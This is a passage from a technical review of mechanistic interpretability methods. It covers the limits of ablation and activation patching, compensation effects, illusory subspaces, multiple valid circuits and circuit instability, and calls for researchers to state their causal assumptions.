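The researchers counted a feature as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and the loss at the concept rose. They excluded features whose concepts were too rare in the third part, and four features with no suitable control, which left 405. Each had three control features from the same layer, with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different concepts, which were tested on the original feature's concept.

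Ablation provided evidence that the network uses 45% of the enriched features, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points, after allowing for features that share a concept. The controls were about as active as the enriched features, so a general disturbance of the network cannot explain the difference. Enrichment therefore gives information about which concept a feature affects, but it does not establish that the network uses the feature. Of the 405 enriched features, 222 passed a demanding test of association but failed the test of use. Even among the ten most enriched features in each layer, ablation provided evidence of use for only 55%.

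The control pass rate of 0.005 slightly overstates the contrast, because each enriched feature was tested once, while a set of three controls counted as passing only if at least two of them passed. If we count only the first control in each set, the rate is 0.02, close to the 0.025 expected by chance at a threshold of 1.96. The difference is then 0.43, which leads to the same conclusion.

The researchers fixed their main comparison in advance, but after a first run they revised parts of the procedure, including the three-way split and the definition of a concept. The first run gave 0.46 for enriched features and 0.07 for controls, so the main finding does not depend on the revisions. It depends more on how the excluded features are treated, since counting them as unsupported lowers the result from 0.45 to 0.31.

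### Could the ablation test have missed real effects?

A feature may fail the test because the network does not use it as claimed or because the test lacks power. Some concepts occurred only about 30 times in the third part of the text, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers ran it on positive controls, which are directions that should pass. For each concept, they computed the direction in activation space that most increases the logit of the concept's token, then ablated that direction.

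In the two layers of Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these positive controls. It supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls. If the test were equally sensitive to real features, about 44% of the enriched features (0.40/0.90) would have the claimed effect, which is still less than half. However, the positive controls were directions chosen for their influence on the concept, so the test probably detects them more easily than ordinary features. The researchers also used the same score to decide which layers had valid controls and to measure detection, which tends to raise the measured detection rate.

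The positive controls failed in Pythia-410M. In one layer, 93% of the ablations harmed the concept less than they harmed other predictions, the reverse of what the researchers intended. The test still supported 42% of the enriched features in that layer, so it could detect some effects. The failure came from how the controls were constructed, and the test's sensitivity there remains unknown.

A second intervention supports the objection more directly. The researchers activated each feature where it was normally silent, rather than removing it where it was active, and checked whether this helped the network predict the concept. This test supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. Neither intervention supported 30% of the features. The 65% figure has no matched controls, so some of the successes may reflect a general effect of adding activations.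 Still, many features that have no detectable effect when removed can change the output when added, so a claim that the network uses a feature has to name the intervention.

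## Does a significant ablation effect show how the network works?

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit using one set of prompts, ablates it on fresh ones, and sees the score fall much further than chance would explain. This result shows that the ablation changes this score on these prompts. Calling the circuit "the mechanism" makes the further claim that the undisturbed network produces the behaviour through these components and no others. Testing more prompts cannot establish that claim, because it only measures the ablation's effect more precisely.

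### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. Zero ablation and strong steering are the most obvious examples, but patching in real values can do it too, because values that are each natural can form an unnatural combination, as with the shuffled thermometer readings. For example, if two activations, a and b, are always equal on real text, copying only a from another prompt can make them differ, which may activate a later neuron that normally never fires.

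*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. In some published experiments, researchers multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15. Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part of it, but misleading if it triggers behaviour the network would not otherwise show. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists several ways to limit the problem, such as resampling activations from other prompts, choosing the replacement value that distorts the network least, and using a generative model to pull edited activations back towards natural ones. Resampling would not have helped with a and b, since the copied value already came from a real prompt.

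### Different ablations give different answers

Different ablations of the same head can have different effects, all measured correctly, because each changes the head's output differently. Suppose the output contains a signal that adds 1 to the logit difference and a constant that later layers rely on, which adds another 2. Replacing the output with its average removes only the signal, so the difference falls by 1. Replacing it with zeros also removes the constant, so the difference falls by 3. Copying the output from a prompt with the opposite answer reverses the signal, so the difference falls by 2.

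Miller, Chughtai and Saunders drew attention to this problem in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) summarises their conclusion that seemingly minor changes to the ablation can greatly change a faithfulness score, and that the score therefore reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

In Makou and colleagues' study of copying circuits, the choice of ablation affected whether edges appeared specialised for token frequency, and by how much. Each circuit came from prompts whose tokens were about equally common in the training text, and some edges appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band. To test whether these edges were specialised, Makou and colleagues added them to a core that all the circuits shared and measured the gain in accuracy. When the edges left out of the circuit carried activations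 from corrupted prompts, the gain was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points larger on the added edges' own band, a significant difference in all five models. With zeros, the difference was at most 1.2 points, but the three largest models could hardly do the task, so any specialisation would have been hard to detect. With average activations, the difference was not significant in any model, although the estimates for the three largest rose to between 5 and 7 points.

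### Compensation by other components

Ablation can understate what a component does if other components make up for the loss. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads began to output the right name, and the heads that work against the right name weakened. McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation, now known as the Hydra effect, between the layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model. If a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference and a backup adds 2 once the name mover is ablated, the measured drop is only 1. Ablating the backup alone may show no drop at all, because it contributes nothing while the name mover is working.

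*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how well ablation detects backup heads. The study set aside three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small, eight of which were known backups. When it ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a random backup ranked above a random other head 60% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. When it first removed the name movers and then ranked heads by how much their ablation effects grew, the figure rose to 94%.

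*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like compensation comes from counterweights, which already oppose a component in the intact network, rather than from backups that take over its work. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score, and another head always subtracts half of whatever the name mover adds. The net contribution is 1.5. Ablating the name mover also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 3, even though nothing has taken over the name mover's work. On the indirect object task, the study found that all seven heads that fitted its rule were counterweights. Normalisation can have a similar effect. Later layers rescale the activations they receive, so removing one head's output can enlarge the contribution of everything that remains.

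### Two paths that each suffice

Testing components one at a time finds no effect when they are perfectly redundant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
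| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting either unit alone to zero never changes the output, so the null hypothesis of no effect is exactly true for each unit, whatever the sample size. But setting both to zero destroys the behaviour. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes are present and each would have been enough on its own.

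Looking for a faithful circuit doesn't settle the question either, because A alone (with B fixed at 0), B alone, and the pair all reproduce the network's output on every input. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair but gives no reason to choose A over B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. No circuit in this network has all three of the strict properties that Shi and colleagues test for. A or B alone isn't independent of the rest of the network, because the other can still do the task. The pair leaves nothing else that could do the task, but it isn't minimal, because either half can be removed.

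A different intervention resolves the ambiguity. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but a description that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out a description that contains only A. Only a description that contains both units predicts every result. The right intervention is easy to find in this network, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and the redundant paths may differ from one prompt to the next.

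### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching can also produce the opposite error, a large effect from a component that normally does nothing for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* using a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it were not. Only the third carries the input to the output.

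Suppose a researcher patches the direction that points equally along the first two units, replacing their average with the average from another run while keeping the difference between them. With x = 1 the units hold (1, 0, 1), and with x = 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). The averages of the first two are 0.5 and 2.5, so patching from the second run into the first adds 2 to each and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patched direction therefore appears to be where the network stores its input, even though the patch didn't change the third unit, which is the one the network uses.

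Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They studied the MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the indirect object task. They searched automatically for one direction in the block's activations that would make the network behave as though the two names had swapped places.

| What they patched in the MLP | Fall in the logit difference |
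|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% |
| The part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% |
| The part of it that later layers cannot read | 0% |

Patching the direction had a large effect, while patching the whole block slightly helped the network give the right answer. The last two rows suggest why. Only the readable part of the direction can affect the output, and that part hardly differs between prompts. The unreadable part does differ, and patching the two together lets this variation change the readable part. The block has many directions that later layers cannot read, because its 3,072 neurons write into a space of 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect.

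Sample splitting would not reveal this error, because the patch should work just as well on fresh prompts. Nor would comparing it with a random direction, which would probably have a far smaller effect. Checking the size of the edit would not help either, because patching one direction never moves an activation further than replacing it whole, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out. Removing the unreadable part of the direction and patching again does help. When Makelov and colleagues did this to a direction in the residual stream (the running sum of the layers' outputs), its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They consider that direction a genuine representation of the names' positions.

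Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network gives the first objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can turn the "illusory" direction into the faithful one, so the distinction in that network depends on the choice of coordinates. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as the MLP and the residual stream.

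*Whose Effect Is It?* also notes that patching the direction Makelov and colleagues accept had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). An effect larger than the whole component's is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an illusion. Researchers still dispute how often dormant pathways mislead them in practice.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

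Even if a circuit uses only natural pathways, other explanations may fit the evidence equally well. The mechanism is identifiable only if the evidence supports a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard checked this in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to try every possible explanation. Makou and colleagues report that the search found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible circuits remained even among those that were both faithful and minimal.

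Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that only one circuit could be responsible for a behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines such a counterexample, calling a circuit strongly non-unique if the network contains two circuits that both reproduce the behaviour within a chosen tolerance and share few edges. Such pairs are easier to find when the tolerance is looser. Asiaee's certificates, for example, used a loose standard of 0.90 recovery and barely distinguished circuits of 3 and 13 heads.

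Conversely, one circuit can serve several tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks. With one common search method on Gemma-2 models, circuits made of whole components had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1 for any two tasks. One model's circuit for logic problems was identical to its circuit for the indirect object task. Circuits made of individual neurons had an index of at most 0.19, except for those for two closely related sets of exam questions. A list of heads and layers can therefore pass an ablation test for a task while leaving out most of what is particular to that task.

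Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on how the researcher compares them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained an ordinary transformer and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero to predict the next step of short logical proofs. The two networks seemed to use largely the same ten attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed tie-breaking rule tends to pick the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was already low, and sometimes close to that of a random baseline.

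### How much circuits vary with the data and settings

In their variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues traced part of the instability to variation in the effects across prompts. They ablated edges of GPT-2 small one at a time and measured the exact effect on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its average. Most automatic searches save time by estimating these effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded their average. A search then keeps the edges whose estimated effects are above some cut-off, so small changes in the estimates can add or remove many edges.

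Across three models and three tasks, resampling the prompts gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while rewording them gave 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index under resampling is at least 0.80. Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. For the greater-than task in a small Llama model, two reasonable settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, for an index of 0.086. Each circuit's answer differed from the whole network's on about a fifth of the prompts.

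Many of the circuits approximated the network poorly, which weakens this evidence for rival mechanisms. Circuits found from resampled prompts disagreed with the whole network on 44% of prompts on average. A difference between two poor approximations doesn't show that there are two good explanations. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since better estimates or more data might remove some of the instability.

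Mahale measured how this variation affects what a researcher would report. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems, and the study tests whether two competent analysts would file the same description of one network. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run, which used GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the ablation, the metric and the wording of the prompts, using only options that other researchers had published. Of 15,840 combinations, or specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then described each circuit's size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

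The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n_c is the number of specifications that give statement c and N is 7,561. The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of specifications, described a large circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, described a small circuit in the late layers.

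Standardising the metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the rate fell to 27.1%. Much of the headline flip rate therefore comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. Even among same-size circuits, more than a quarter of the pairs disagreed about where in the network the behaviour mainly takes place.

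Under the same conditions, random circuits had an average flip rate of 38.2%, so the searches did find something. But in a version of the comparison that kept size in the statements, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones only up to 200 edges, and were less stable between 500 and 2,000. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch every head and MLP in the network, so they all produce the same statement, and their consistency is not evidence about the task.

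Mahale studied one model and one task, and has registered a replication on a second model but not yet run it.

### Do different circuits perform the same computation?

Two circuits with different edges may still be versions of the same mechanism, and Makou and colleagues conclude that their copying circuits were. Edges that appeared in only one frequency band's circuits raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, transferring the network's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another made the network output the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as transferring it within a band.

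Their methods could have detected separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these networks, separate ablations confirmed that the two tasks relied on different parts. The average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same task and 0.21 between circuits for different tasks, and the edges specific to one task did not help with the other. The difference between the tasks was deliberately large, so this check does not show that the methods would detect a subtler one in a real language model.

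Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about the indirect object circuits by checking whether they succeeded on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Given how often the circuits were right, agreement would be about 59.7% if their successes were unrelated, so κ was only 0.015. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, and a third of the circuits had ten edges, so many barely explained the behaviour. But κ never exceeded 0.047 at any size, even where accuracy reached about 95%.

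Makou and colleagues report much higher agreement, 78% to 93%, between their circuits in the four larger models, but these circuits were also more accurate. Circuits that are right 88% to 96% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts. The raw agreement is therefore little evidence of a common mechanism, and the case for one depends on the transfer and copying experiments.

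The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the tokens and kept the search the same, while Mahale changed the search. Both results could be correct, because a network might use one mechanism for a task even if some searches recover only poor fragments of it.

To learn whether two circuits do the same thing, a researcher has to run each on the other's prompts, because overlap alone cannot settle the question. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, yet average accuracy fell only from 88% to 86% when they tested a circuit on another band. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes two versions of a task in which the model must track which attribute belongs to which object. The most important edges of the two versions' circuits overlapped more,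 with an index of 0.46, but the first version's circuit had a faithfulness of 39% on the second version, compared with 93% for the second version's own circuit.

### Stating what a claim assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about networks should state the assumptions under which those claims follow from the evidence, as economists do. They recommend that researchers state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. Researchers should then list the assumptions in a numbered section, test each main one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the indirect object circuit, the assumptions would be that it contains every path the network uses for the task, that patching does not activate other paths, and that the logit difference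 captures the behaviour. A large effect on the logit difference does not test any of these assumptions.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately and one person did the coding, so the result doesn't measure how common the omission is. They report the same result for 30 papers, but the coders for those read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have known what sections a paper contained.

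Lin and Liu ask for no particular statistical framework, only that papers state the assumptions their interventions already need. This is their reply to critics who might say that interpretability is too young for formal requirements. Critics might also say that the new sections would become boilerplate, and Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should look for substance. Stating an assumption does not make it true, but readers would know which experiment to try next. If a paper stated that it assumed patching activates no dormant path, for example, readers could test this with the decomposition that Makelov and colleagues used.

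Claims about components can still be tested despite these problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that there is no single correct explanation of a network, but that finding the best one becomes an objective problem once the researcher fixes the inputs and interventions to explain, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. In the two-path network, A alone reproduces the output when B is zero, and setting both to zero destroys the behaviour. Either claim could have been false, and neither depends on which unit is called the mechanism. Similarly, discovering a rival circuit would not refute the claim that replacing head 9.9's output with its three-name average lowers the logit difference over a stated set of sentences.

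If several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It adds that a researcher who believes the network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Considering fewer interventions cannot provide this evidence. When some explanation fits every result exactly, adding interventions can only rule out rival explanations, so removing interventions can only let rivals back in.
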